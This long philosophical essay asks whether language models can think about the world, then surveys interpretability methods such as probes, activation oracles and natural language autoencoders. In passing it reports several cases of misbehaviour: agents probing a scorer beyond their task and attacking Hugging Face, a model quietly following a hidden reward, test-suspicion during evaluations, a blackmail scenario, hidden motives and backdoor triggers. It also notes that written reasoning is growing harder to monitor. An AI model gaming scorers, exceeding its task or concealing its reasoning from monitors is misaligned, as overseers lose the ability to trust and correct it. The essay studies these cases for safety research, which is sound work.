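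Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note. Harnad can reply that these people have handled metal and felt heavy things, so their definitions lead back to something they know directly. A text model's definitions lead there too, but only through the people who wrote its training text. The disagreement is about whether a speaker must have grounded some words directly or can rely on other people having done so. People born blind don't settle it, because they know "red" through other people but have grounded many other words by touch.

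In *An Unconventional Look at AI*, written during the search for a Covid-19 vaccine, Salay argues that thinking about the world takes more than sensory input. An image classifier can sort pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, but in her view it deals only with pixels, and the cats and dogs exist only for the people looking at its results. An animal can learn that smoke goes with fire because the two occur together. But to learn what a shout of "Fire!" means, she says, a creature needs many encounters with fires, alarms and people running, and must stay in contact with them long enough for each situation to unfold.

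The obvious objection to Salay's argument is that a retina only deals with light. Salay would answer that the whole animal perceives, just as a car moves down the road although none of its parts drives. That is reasonable, but it doesn't separate animals from machines, because we can also ask what a whole AI system does. A coding agent, for example, may work with the same files for hours and track how they change. Salay also expected learning systems to have little success with complicated social situations, but they have done far better than expected.

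### The octopus and the bear

*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, uses a thought experiment to make the best-known argument about language models. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

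The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus can pass as B by replying with the kind of praise B usually gives. Then A writes that a bear is chasing her and she has only some sticks, and asks what to do. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, and A then realizes that she wasn't talking to B.

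Behind the story is a definition. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation

$$M\subseteq E\times I,$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions in a language and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, the things people use those expressions to get across. $M$ contains pairs such as the sentence "It's raining" and the intent to tell someone about the rain. A system that has seen only members of $E$, they argue, has no way to learn which members of $I$ go with them.

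The octopus story has turned out to be wrong as a prediction about behaviour. Leading models give sensible advice about bears because they have read a great deal about them, whereas the octopus had read only the messages of two people who had never mentioned bears. A human reader who had never heard of bears would be no more help to A, even with perfect eyesight, so the octopus may fail because it lacks information rather than because it lacks senses.

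Bender and Koller can reply that good advice about bears only shows that we need a harder test, and that their definition still stands. But which expressions from $E$ people write depends partly on what is happening around them. People write "It's raining" mostly when it is raining, and then write about umbrellas and leaking roofs. The order of words often follows the order of events, as in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici", an example Coelho Mollo and Millière use to show that form and meaning are not fully separate. Text models have also recovered much of the similarity that people perceive between different colours and between different pitches. So the expressions carry some information about what people use them for, though perhaps not enough to determine which thing each word refers to.

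Bender and Koller think a machine could learn meaning if its training data connected language with something outside language, such as pictures. Their argument therefore supports the claim that a machine needs more than text to learn meaning, but not that it needs human senses.

### Thinking with no senses at all

Chalmers asks whether thought needs any senses. He uses the term "pure thinker" for a being that can think but has never been able to sense or even picture anything. In the eleventh century, the Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar being, a man created fully grown and floating in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he couldn't feel them. Avicenna thought this man would still know that he existed. The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes.

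Chalmers argues that pure thinkers are possible:

1. We can conceive of a being without senses that thinks about arithmetic, for example by proving that there are infinitely many primes.
2. If we can conceive of something, it is possible unless we have a particular reason to think otherwise.
3. Nobody has found a good reason to think otherwise in this case.
4. So thinking does not require senses.

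A thinker without senses (a "pure thinker") might be conceivable but still impossible, just as water without hydrogen turned out to be impossible once chemists discovered what water is. Chalmers considers several theories that would rule out pure thinkers, including that every concept is partly made up of sensory experience and that every thought partly consists of bodily activity. He finds these theories plausible for some concepts, such as *red*, but not for all, and they would have to hold for all to rule out pure thinkers. If thinking did turn out to have a sensory ingredient, he would say that an AI system could do something just as good without it, which he calls "schminking".

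A pure thinker, which has no senses, could think about numbers, logic and causes, and could wonder whether anything outside it was producing its thoughts. It could not fully grasp *red*, *loud* or *painful*, or what it is to dance. It would also have no connection with particular things, so it could think about "the first person to do such-and-such" but arguably not about Barack Obama.

A pure thinker that could also read and write could think about much more. It could learn who Obama is from sentences about him, as most people did. It still wouldn't fully grasp the concept *red*. Chalmers compares it to Mary, an imaginary scientist who has learned all the physical facts about colour in a black-and-white room but has never seen a colour.

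None of this shows that a language model thinks, and Chalmers doesn't claim that one does. He also raises a puzzle about models that take images as input. A picture file and a written description of every pixel contain the same numbers, as a red pixel and the code #FF0000 do, so a powerful model could process either in much the same way. It would be odd if the model had sensory concepts when given the picture but not when given the description. Chalmers tentatively suggests that processing the description well enough might count as a kind of sensing. If so, the first premise of the argument against language models would be doubtful even for models that take only text.

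### Reference through other people

Externalists think that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as the word's history and how other people use it. Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that a name starts when someone gives it to a person or thing, and reaches later speakers through a chain of people who learn it from one another. We can learn about Obama from sentences because somebody at the start of the chain met him. A student who knows almost nothing about Aristotle, or has some facts wrong, can still ask a question about him.

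In Hilary Putnam's example, an ant's trail in the sand happens to look like Churchill but doesn't depict him, because he played no part in the trail's history. A language model's sentences about Churchill are connected to him, because people who knew of him wrote the text it learned from. Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers and lakes contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. A person there might have the same thoughts running through her head as someone here, but by "water" she means the other liquid. Chalmers applies this to machines, arguing that two identical text systems, one on each planet, would refer to different liquids even though neither had ever encountered either one.

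In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) develop externalism for AI systems using a fictional program called SmartCredit. A bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. She asks why that number is about her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 artificial neurons, and the roughly 100,000 numbers that describe her, such as her Twitter follower count. She can watch the arithmetic from start to finish and find nothing in it about creditworthiness.

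The programmers had trained the network on millions of old cases until its scores matched those of human credit assessors. With other data, the same program could have learned to predict people's favourite films. On an externalist theory, this history makes 550 a verdict on Lucie's credit. Cappelen and Dever think existing externalist theories describe the relevant history in terms that fit only people, so they look for more general conditions that a machine could meet.

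However, a system's history doesn't always settle what its outputs are about. SmartCredit learned to match human assessors, so its score for Lucie might be about how likely she is to repay, or about what an assessor would have said. If the assessors distrusted everyone from her neighbourhood, the same score could be wrong about her likelihood of repaying but right about the assessor's judgment.

Putnam denied that a machine could inherit reference this easily. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), where the ant appears, he discussed a machine that could chat about apples but had no sense organs. He accepted that its programmers had seen apples, but thought this link was much too weak, because the machine would go on chatting just as before if every apple disappeared. This can't be enough to rule out reference, since people went on talking about dodos long after the last one died. A language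 model also has a much closer link to apples than Putnam's machine, because a vast number of people wrote the sentences it learned from, often with apples in front of them.

A more serious difficulty is that Kripke's chain depends on intentions. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, the name no longer refers to the emperor when she calls the animal. To continue the chain, she has to intend to use the name as the people she learned it from did. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* raises a similar problem for all words. It argues that almost any expression has several possible meanings, that the speaker's intentions have to determine which one applies, and that language models have no intentions. On this view, the word "bank" in a model's story about fishing would not mean the side of a river or anything else.

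Whether models have intentions is disputed. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models satisfy the main philosophical theories of representation, and a coding agent that announces a change and then makes it behaves as if it had intended to. Requiring a full human intention may also be too strict. A toddler who says "Grandma" probably has no intention to use the word as the rest of her family does, but she is still talking about her grandmother.

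### States with the job of tracking the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid relying on intentions. They want to explain how an internal state can have intrinsic meaning, which is meaning that doesn't depend on anyone interpreting it. Drawing on theories of how brain states represent things, they give two conditions:

1. The state carries information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes.
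2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information.

Smoke carries information about fire, but that isn't enough to make it a representation, or every effect would represent its cause. A representation must also have a function, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive. Having a function makes mistakes possible. Some neurons in the visual cortex, for example, have the function of detecting edges. In the Kanizsa illusion, three notched discs make people see the edges of a triangle that isn't there, and these neurons fire anyway. Their firing is a mistake because they are failing to perform their function.

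Language models meet the first condition through their training text. Meeting the second is harder, because a model's initial training rewards it only for predicting text. It minimises

$$-\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and nothing in this formula is about dogs or rain. But developers then train models further on people's preferences. Suppose that judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the one that contains more truth. Training then strengthens the internal states that lead to true answers, and whether an answer about dogs is true depends on dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that those states acquire the function of tracking dogs.

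A more cautious argument is that predicting text can sometimes be enough for a system to think about the world. Researchers trained a small model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It developed internal states that recorded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When the researchers changed one of these states, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board. Keeping track of the board is an efficient way to predict moves, so training favoured it. Ordinary text is much messier than Othello, and proponents of this argument expect the same thing to happen only in some areas.

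On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, a perfect copy of a model can lack the original's representations. If someone filled a network with random numbers and happened to get exactly the weights of a trained chatbot, it would give the same answers, but its states would represent nothing. Many people will find that hard to accept, since no test could tell the two systems apart. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that without a history, nothing makes some of the copy's answers successes and others failures. The copy could acquire representations fairly quickly with some further training.

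Grindrod objects that most of a model's abilities come from the earlier stage of training, so it would be strange if a brief final stage determined whether its states are about the world. One reply is that how capable a system is and whether its states mean anything are separate questions, since a simple animal may have meaningful states but very few abilities.

I think the bigger problem is that real judges can't see the truth directly.

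In training, judges approve answers that seem true to them. If the judges were like the sighted people who said that sharks have skin rather than scales, training would favour states that lead to the same mistake. It isn't clear whether those states would have the function of tracking sharks or of tracking what people believe about sharks. This matters less where training checks answers against something other than opinion, for example by running a program to see whether it works.

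In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding language. Wojciech Kryszak asked in a comment how the theory distinguishes a language model from a simple automatic controller, which engineers also adjust until it guides behaviour successfully. Perhaps the theory shouldn't distinguish them very sharply, since even a fuel gauge can represent the fuel level without understanding it.

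Some critics think this makes the conclusion too easy to reach. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that if grounding is possible without understanding, then understanding must be something else, such as being aware that one understands. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that the connection between a representation and the thing it refers to is the one that matters, but considers the problem unsolved.

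### Meaning as a place in a network

In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning comes mainly from how concepts relate to one another. "Unicorn" has a meaning although there are no unicorns. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in meaning, so meaning can't just be reference. On this view, someone has the concept of debt if she connects it in the right ways with borrowing, owing and repaying. A language model that has learned these connections has at least part of the concept, whatever senses it has or lacks.

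The idea that a word gets its meaning from the inferences it supports works best for words like "and". Anyone who can infer "It's cold" and "It's wet" from "It's cold and wet", and can combine the two again, knows what "and" means. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this, but think that such words are a small and special group. Knowing that dogs are furry pets connects the word "dog" with the words "furry" and "pet", but doesn't connect any of these words to actual dogs.

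Twin Earth illustrates the same difficulty, as does the colour wheel without labels. On both planets "water" has the same connections with "rain", "thirst" and "river", but it refers to different liquids. Real languages are less symmetrical than an evenly spaced wheel, so the pattern of connections may rule out nearly all the wrong interpretations, but it may still need an anchor. Michael Ventris worked out much of how the signs of Linear B related to one another before he could read any of them. He made his breakthrough by guessing that certain words named Cretan towns, including Knossos.

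Piantadosi and Hill can reply that a network of concepts could be rich enough for thought even if it didn't settle what every word refers to. That is plausible for *debt* or *prime number* but less convincing for *rain*, where they need to answer the constitutive conclusion. Their theory combines well with externalism, though, since relations among concepts could explain how a model reasons about rain, and the history of its training text could explain why that reasoning is about rain.

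### Goals of one's own

A system might have all these connections and still not care whether anything it produces is true. *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (Science and Culture, November 2026) discusses a book by Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland, who see much in common between brains and language models but say that today's AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own". The goals belong largely to the designers, who choose the training data and the rewards. People, by contrast, have brain systems that let a goal shape what they do, sometimes for a decade or more.

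An argument against aboutness needs a further premise that connects it with goals:

1. An internal state is about something only if it matters to the system whether the state is accurate.
2. Accuracy matters to a system only if the system has goals of its own.
3. An AI system's goals belong to its designers and users.
4. So an AI system's internal states are not about anything.

*Desire homuncularism* expresses a related doubt. It quotes the philosopher Keith Frankish's description of language models as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they have plenty of information but no real wants. It suggests that a mind may need the sort of caring that living things have, which builds up from many small parts that each care about something. But the paper defines this caring by its function, so a machine could have it in principle.

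The usual reply is that training or deployment can supply goals. People didn't choose their hunger or their fear of heights either, and a goal can be somebody's own wherever it came from. When a user asks a coding agent to repair a program, the agent has to represent the files accurately or the repair will fail. OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task when they tried to find out how the scorer worked.

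A defender of the argument can say that the agent loses nothing when it fails. A mouse that is wrong about a cat may die, while an agent that is wrong about a file produces a failed test and the session ends. This difference may matter a lot for whether we owe the agent anything, but it seems less relevant to whether the agent can think about the world. Someone so severely depressed that she no longer cares about anything can still look out of the window and believe that it is raining, and her belief is about the rain.

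### What each theory requires

The theories differ on whether a system needs its own senses to think about the world, and on whether it needs a causal link to the things it thinks about.

| Theory | Own senses | Causal link with the world | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harnad | Yes | Yes | A feeling of understanding, for understanding in the full sense |
| Salay | Yes | Yes | Sustained contact with things, and a community that uses symbols |
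| Bender and Koller | No | Yes, through more than text | A connection between expressions and what people use them to communicate |
| Kripke; Cappelen and Dever | No | Yes, possibly through other people | The right kind of history |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | No | Yes, possibly through other people | Selection for carrying information |
| Piantadosi and Hill | No | No | The right relations among concepts |
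| Chalmers, on arithmetic and logic | No | No | Concepts that play the right part in reasoning |
| Searle | No | Not enough by itself | The causal powers of a brain |
| The argument from goals | No | Not enough by itself | Goals of the system's own |

Only Harnad and Salay supply the premise about senses that the constitutive version needs, and neither requires human eyes or hands. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robot models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from language, camera images, the positions of their own joints and records of movements. A robot that learned the word "cup" while picking up cups would have at least some of the direct grounding that Harnad says ChatGPT lacks.

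## Reading beliefs and goals from a system's internal activity

If an AI system can have internal states that are about cups or rain, an interpreter would like to examine those states rather than only guess at them from the system's answers. The main argument's first premise, that people judge understanding by interpreting behaviour, leaves out the possibility of examining them.

### Lewis's problem of Karl

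In his 1974 version of radical interpretation, David Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including everything that happens in his brain, but nothing about his mind. The problem is to work out from those facts what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Davidson's interpreter, by contrast, had only behaviour to go on. Lewis wanted to be able to state each belief in both Karl's language and ours. He also allowed for degrees of belief, so Karl might be 25% sure that it will rain.

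Lewis said that this was not a real-life task, because nobody knows that much about a person's brain. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that we know nearly that much about AI systems. Researchers can look up a network's structure, weights and activations, and rerun it with any change they like. Chalmers calls the AI version of Lewis's project propositional interpretability because it aims to find a system's propositional attitudes, which are stances towards a claim, such as believing it or wanting it to be true.

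Much research looks for concepts inside models, but Chalmers argues that finding concepts is not enough to identify a model's beliefs and goals. Suppose the concept *earthquake* is active in a model that advises a city. The model may be predicting an earthquake, ruling one out, working out what would happen if there were one, or trying to cause one, and the city would want to know which.

Chalmers proposes building a thought log, a program that takes in the facts about a system's computation and lists its attitudes as they change. His example is a chess program that is about to move its queen:

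| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Win this game |
| Judgement, 80% confident | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | Move the queen to f8 |
| Action | Moves the queen to f8 |

Someone watching the game could guess both goals from the move. But she couldn't tell whether the program was 80% confident in it, or only 30% confident and had found no better move.

No log could list all of a system's beliefs, because there are endlessly many. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France also believes, in a sense, that either Paris is in France or pigs can fly. Chalmers suggests logging only the judgements that are active at the time, or the most important ones. He would also like the log to record the system's reasons by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it.

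Chalmers says we can log an AI system's "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind and which even a thermostat can have. This avoids an objection many people will raise, that AI systems have no beliefs to log because only something with a mind can believe anything. But it also means that entries in a log are not enough to show understanding. The entries would also have to be connected, so that a change in one belief led to sensible changes in others.

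### Information and use

To write a log, researchers need a rule for deciding what an internal state represents. Chalmers finds two criteria in most philosophical theories of the subject. The information criterion is based on what causes a state. If part of a network becomes active when the input is a picture of a cat, and not otherwise, it carries information about cats. The use criterion is based on the state's effects. If increasing the same activity makes the system talk about cats or look for them, the system is using it to deal with cats.

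Theories increasingly combine information and use because neither criterion works well alone. The information criterion suits perception, but it is hard to say what would regularly cause a state that represents democracy. The use criterion works better for abstract ideas, but it often leaves several interpretations open.

One well-known experiment relied almost entirely on how a model uses information. Meng and colleagues found activations in the middle of the language model GPT-J that were crucial to its completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". When they adjusted that part of the model, it answered "Rome". It also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the change affected more than one sentence. But when later researchers gave an edited model the beginning of a sentence about a tower in Rome, it didn't supply the name of the Eiffel Tower. A person who thought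 the tower was in Rome could complete both sentences. Meng and colleagues had changed something that functions in some ways like a belief, but calling it a belief would overstate what they found.

### The Othello board

Kenneth Li and colleagues' 2023 experiment with Othello-GPT, the small model trained only on lists of Othello moves, is a better example because it met both criteria. In Othello, two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list such as "d3, c5" doesn't mention the colour of any disc.

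The researchers first looked for the board in the network's activations, using probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to answer one question from a vector of activations. In its simplest form, a probe for "there is a black disc on e4" answers yes if

$$w\cdot a+b>0,$$

where $a$ is the vector of activations and training sets the weights $w$ and the number $b$. Li and colleagues knew the true board at every point in every game, so they could train the probes on some positions and test them on others. The probes could tell positions with a black disc on a given square from positions without one. This meets the information criterion.

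Being able to decode the board from a network's internal activity doesn't show that the network uses that information. Anyone who knows all the moves can work out the position of every disc, so a record of the moves carries that information even if the network never uses it.

The second step was to change the activations. Suppose black has opened with d3. The disc on e4 is still black, and white has three legal replies: c3, c5 and e3. If the disc on e4 were white, e3 would be illegal and white could play on any of the five squares from c2 to c6. So if the network relies on the activations that represent the disc on e4, and a researcher changes them to represent a white disc, the network should stop suggesting e3 and start suggesting c2, c4 and c6, even though the list of moves is the same.

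When Li and colleagues made changes of this kind, the network's moves suited the altered board, which meets the use criterion. An observer who saw only legal moves couldn't have known whether the network kept track of the board or had picked up rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which. The experiment therefore counts against the first premise, if the premise means that we have only ordinary behaviour to go on. The researchers still had to look at the network's moves, but their changes led it to make moves it would never have made otherwise.

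Goals are harder to find this way. Researchers need examples with known answers to train a probe, and nobody has a set of activations reliably labelled with the goals behind them. Each probe also detects only what it was trained to detect. Feng and colleagues partly got round this limit by training one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to match them. From a short story about several people, the probes could extract the claim that Greg lives in Italy, but they couldn't extract a claim that nobody had thought to look for.

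### Turning activations into text

The easiest log to get is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. It is already in English, and METR's investigators used such reasoning to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Chalmers warns that it leaves a lot out and is often an inaccurate account of how a model reached its answer. Lindsey (2026), who leads interpretability work at Anthropic, worries in *Interpretability team priorities update* that written reasoning is becoming less useful. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

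Other methods produce text from the activations themselves. *LatentQA* describes training a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, and Anthropic published work on such question-answering models, called activation oracles, in December 2025. In May 2026 it introduced a method that needs no questions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains how it works, using three copies of a model:

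1. The first copy reads some text as usual, and the researchers record its activations at one point.
2. The second copy receives this vector and writes a short description of it in English.
3. The third copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector.

Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstructed vector is close to the original. A description that leaves out something important makes the vector harder to reconstruct, so the descriptions should become more informative.

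Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure success with the score

$$1-\frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstructed vectors}}{\text{average squared distance of the original vectors from their mean}}.$$

The method scored between 0.6 and 0.8 for the Claude models studied, on a scale where guessing the average vector every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

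A description could score highly without meaning what it appears to mean, because the two copies might develop a private code, such as one that carries information in the order of the sentences. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

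They also tried the method on texts where they could tell what information the activations should contain. The descriptions became more accurate over training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. These tests correspond to the information criterion.

To test whether the model uses the information in these descriptions, the researchers edited them. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended the line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and also changed related words such as "carrots". They turned both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. When the added vector was large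 enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

The poem is an imperfect test because putting "mouse" into the description might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions included the reward for even numbers. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and adjusted the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

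This is close to an entry in a thought log, since the researchers found something like the belief that even numbers earn a reward, changed it, and saw the model act accordingly. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the instructions, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

The researchers could sometimes check a description against other evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the one obvious cue in the message, the word "vodka". The researchers guessed that someone had translated the questions in some of the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found training data that matched this guess.

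No such evidence is available for what a model suspects. Anthropic tests how its models behave in invented situations, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while writing code, 16% of transcripts had descriptions that mentioned a test or evaluation, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. To check whether the descriptions reflected a real suspicion, the researchers made the test questions more realistic, and separately pushed the activations towards or away from a pattern linked with being tested. The number of such descriptions generally rose and fell as expected.

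This is good evidence that the descriptions track something like suspicion, but not that they measure how strong it is. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions missed suspicions that the model had written down, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

The descriptions also contain many false details. One description of the activations for the couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than specific ones, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Researchers discovered this by comparing descriptions with the text the model was reading. They can't check claims about what the model was thinking this way, but those claims probably contain made-up details too.

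Another weakness of activation oracles is that a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10%. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can guess plausibly without using the activations, so a description that mentions Russian unprompted is better evidence.

In a December 2026 statement of Anthropic's current view, Lindsey said that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that his team had moved away from that aim towards work that should help with safety within 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic now bases some of its monitors for deployed models on such tools. But the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar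 move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One experiment gives a rough idea of how much reading a model's activations can help, and how unreliable it still is. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive: to do whatever it believed the automatic scorers used in training would rate highly, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI investigator that could read descriptions of the model's activations, but not its training data, discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for looking inside the model.

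### Reading human concepts into a machine

Researchers who study activations don't have to rely on behaviour alone, but they still have to interpret what they find, and they describe it with human concepts. The second premise, that an interpreter must have enough in common with the system, therefore applies to activations as much as to speech.

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) argues that descriptions of a model's beliefs and goals often reflect the researchers' categories instead of the model's. It borrows the term "inscription error" from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. Researchers make this error when they impose their own categories on a system, then treat finding them there as a discovery.

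Pafla and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's research on how a Claude model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found one group of features for Texas and another for capitals, which together led to "Austin". But they had sorted the features into these groups by hand, and the method gave interpretable results for only about 35% of prompts. Pafla and colleagues think neural networks work well partly because nobody has to divide the world into categories for them first, and that researchers are now reintroducing such categories to interpret them.

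Researchers can misread a model's internal features. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers found a feature in a small model that seemed to stand for God. They later learned that features of this kind could also respond to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and even to text with no apparent connection. Different teams also produced different maps of the same model.

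Anthropic's text method has a version of the same problem. Before the main training, the researchers asked another Claude model to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at a given point in a text. They then used its answers as examples to teach the second copy to write descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases. If the descriptions resemble human thoughts, that may be partly because the second copy first learned to write them by imitating another model's guesses.

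However, researchers can discover that they have used the wrong category. In 2020 a group that included Nick Cammarata described a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats and cars. It became a standard example of how networks pack unrelated things together. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata now thinks the cats and cars have a V shape in common. A cat's pointed face has this shape, as does the front of a car seen from an angle. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. The researchers' category, "cats and cars", gave no reason to expect a response to a pool table.

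"V shape" is also a human category, so Pafla and colleagues could say that one inscription has replaced another. But the new inscription predicts more, and a pool table could have proved it wrong. The Othello experiment could also have proved its interpretation wrong. If the researchers had imposed the idea of a board on a network that didn't represent one, changing the supposed disc on e4 should not have produced moves that suit the changed board.

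Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is optimistic about how far this can go. He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one recent language model have one main function, if we count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. An automated study he started at OpenAI in 2023 found interpretations for only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work important but notes that the two figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata says his figure depends on what one counts as one thing, so a researcher's own categories could influence it. A follow-up by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, addresses this by testing whether short descriptions of neurons can predict when those neurons become active.

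### Explanation as something people do together

Pafla and colleagues' second objection would hold even if the researchers' categories were right. They think people come to understand a system by using it together, and that a description of its internal workings rarely helps. On their view, a system is explainable if it gives people things they can change, check and argue about while they work. They call this embodied explainability.

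They imagine an urgent-care clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. It uses the score

$$s=1.0\,E+1.0\,T+0.5\,A-1.0\,N.$$

Each letter is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. $E$ is an abnormal heart tracing, $T$ is a raised level of troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), $A$ is an age over 65, and $N$ is a clear cause unrelated to the heart. A patient who scores 2 or more sees the specialist.

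A nurse enters an abnormal tracing and an age over 65 while the troponin result is still pending, and the score is 1.5. When the result comes back raised, she updates the entry and the score rises to 2.5. If a doctor asks why the patient is now a priority, the nurse can point to the tracing and the troponin. Anyone in the clinic can check her answer or dispute the rule.

The clinic then adds a chatbot, which recommends the specialist for the same patient and gives sensible reasons. The doctor asks what would happen if the troponin were normal and nothing else changed. The chatbot replies that this depends on the overall picture and that it would still lean towards the specialist. The doctor wanted to know how that change would affect the decision, but got more text to interpret.

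The example shows that an explanation can sound good and be of little use to the people who need it, but the staff could still test what the chatbot is responding to. They could enter the same case twenty times with a raised troponin level and twenty times with a normal one, and compare the recommendations. If the recommendations changed consistently with the level, the doctor would know that the chatbot was responding to it. If they varied at random, she would know not to rely on the chatbot. Pafla and colleagues allow that a larger system could be explainable in their sense if it gave users an explicit record that they could edit. The experiment with the couplet is an early step in this direction, since the researchers edited a description and the model's behaviour changed.

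Being explainable is also different from understanding. The scoring rule is as explainable as a system can be, but it doesn't understand anything about hearts. It can't say why troponin matters or suspect that someone has entered another patient's results. A colleague may understand hearts very well but be unable to explain how she knew a patient was seriously ill. Pafla and colleagues are mainly concerned with what people need from a system to work with it, and they could be right about that whatever the system believes or understands.

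### What a log in English would leave out

A log that correctly recorded every thought English can express would still have gaps if the system also had alien content. For example, the imaginary data-mining system that found a single factor causing a community's early deaths might judge that a flock of birds has this factor. A log could record this judgement, how confident the system was, what led to the judgement and what the system did next, but it would need a made-up word for the factor itself. Lewis's format allows for this, since he let an interpreter state a belief in Karl's own language. Chalmers suggests that we may need new notation for contents that neither language can express. A reader could still follow a log with these additions for most purposes, much like a translation with a few words left in the original.

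Anthropic's method never leaves anything untranslated, because the second copy always writes something. If an activation stood for the unnamed factor, the description might mention illness or bad weather, and a reader would notice nothing unusual. The reconstruction score might suggest that something was missing. It is 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variation in the activations is unexplained. Some of that could be alien content, but it could equally be noise or ordinary detail that didn't fit into a few hundred words.

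In some early runs, the researchers skipped the initial training in writing descriptions. The text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction score went up. This suggests that plain English is not the most efficient way to record an activation, but it isn't evidence of alien thoughts, since even a shopping list becomes unreadable when a computer compresses it.

A model may also have information that it can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models secretly trained to misbehave in response to a trigger, which may be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, found that Claude can report on only a small set of its representations and that much more of its processing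 is automatic. Similarly, hardly anyone can say how she keeps her balance or recognises her mother's face. We don't usually count such processes among a person's beliefs and goals, so a log could leave them out and still be a good record of what she thinks.

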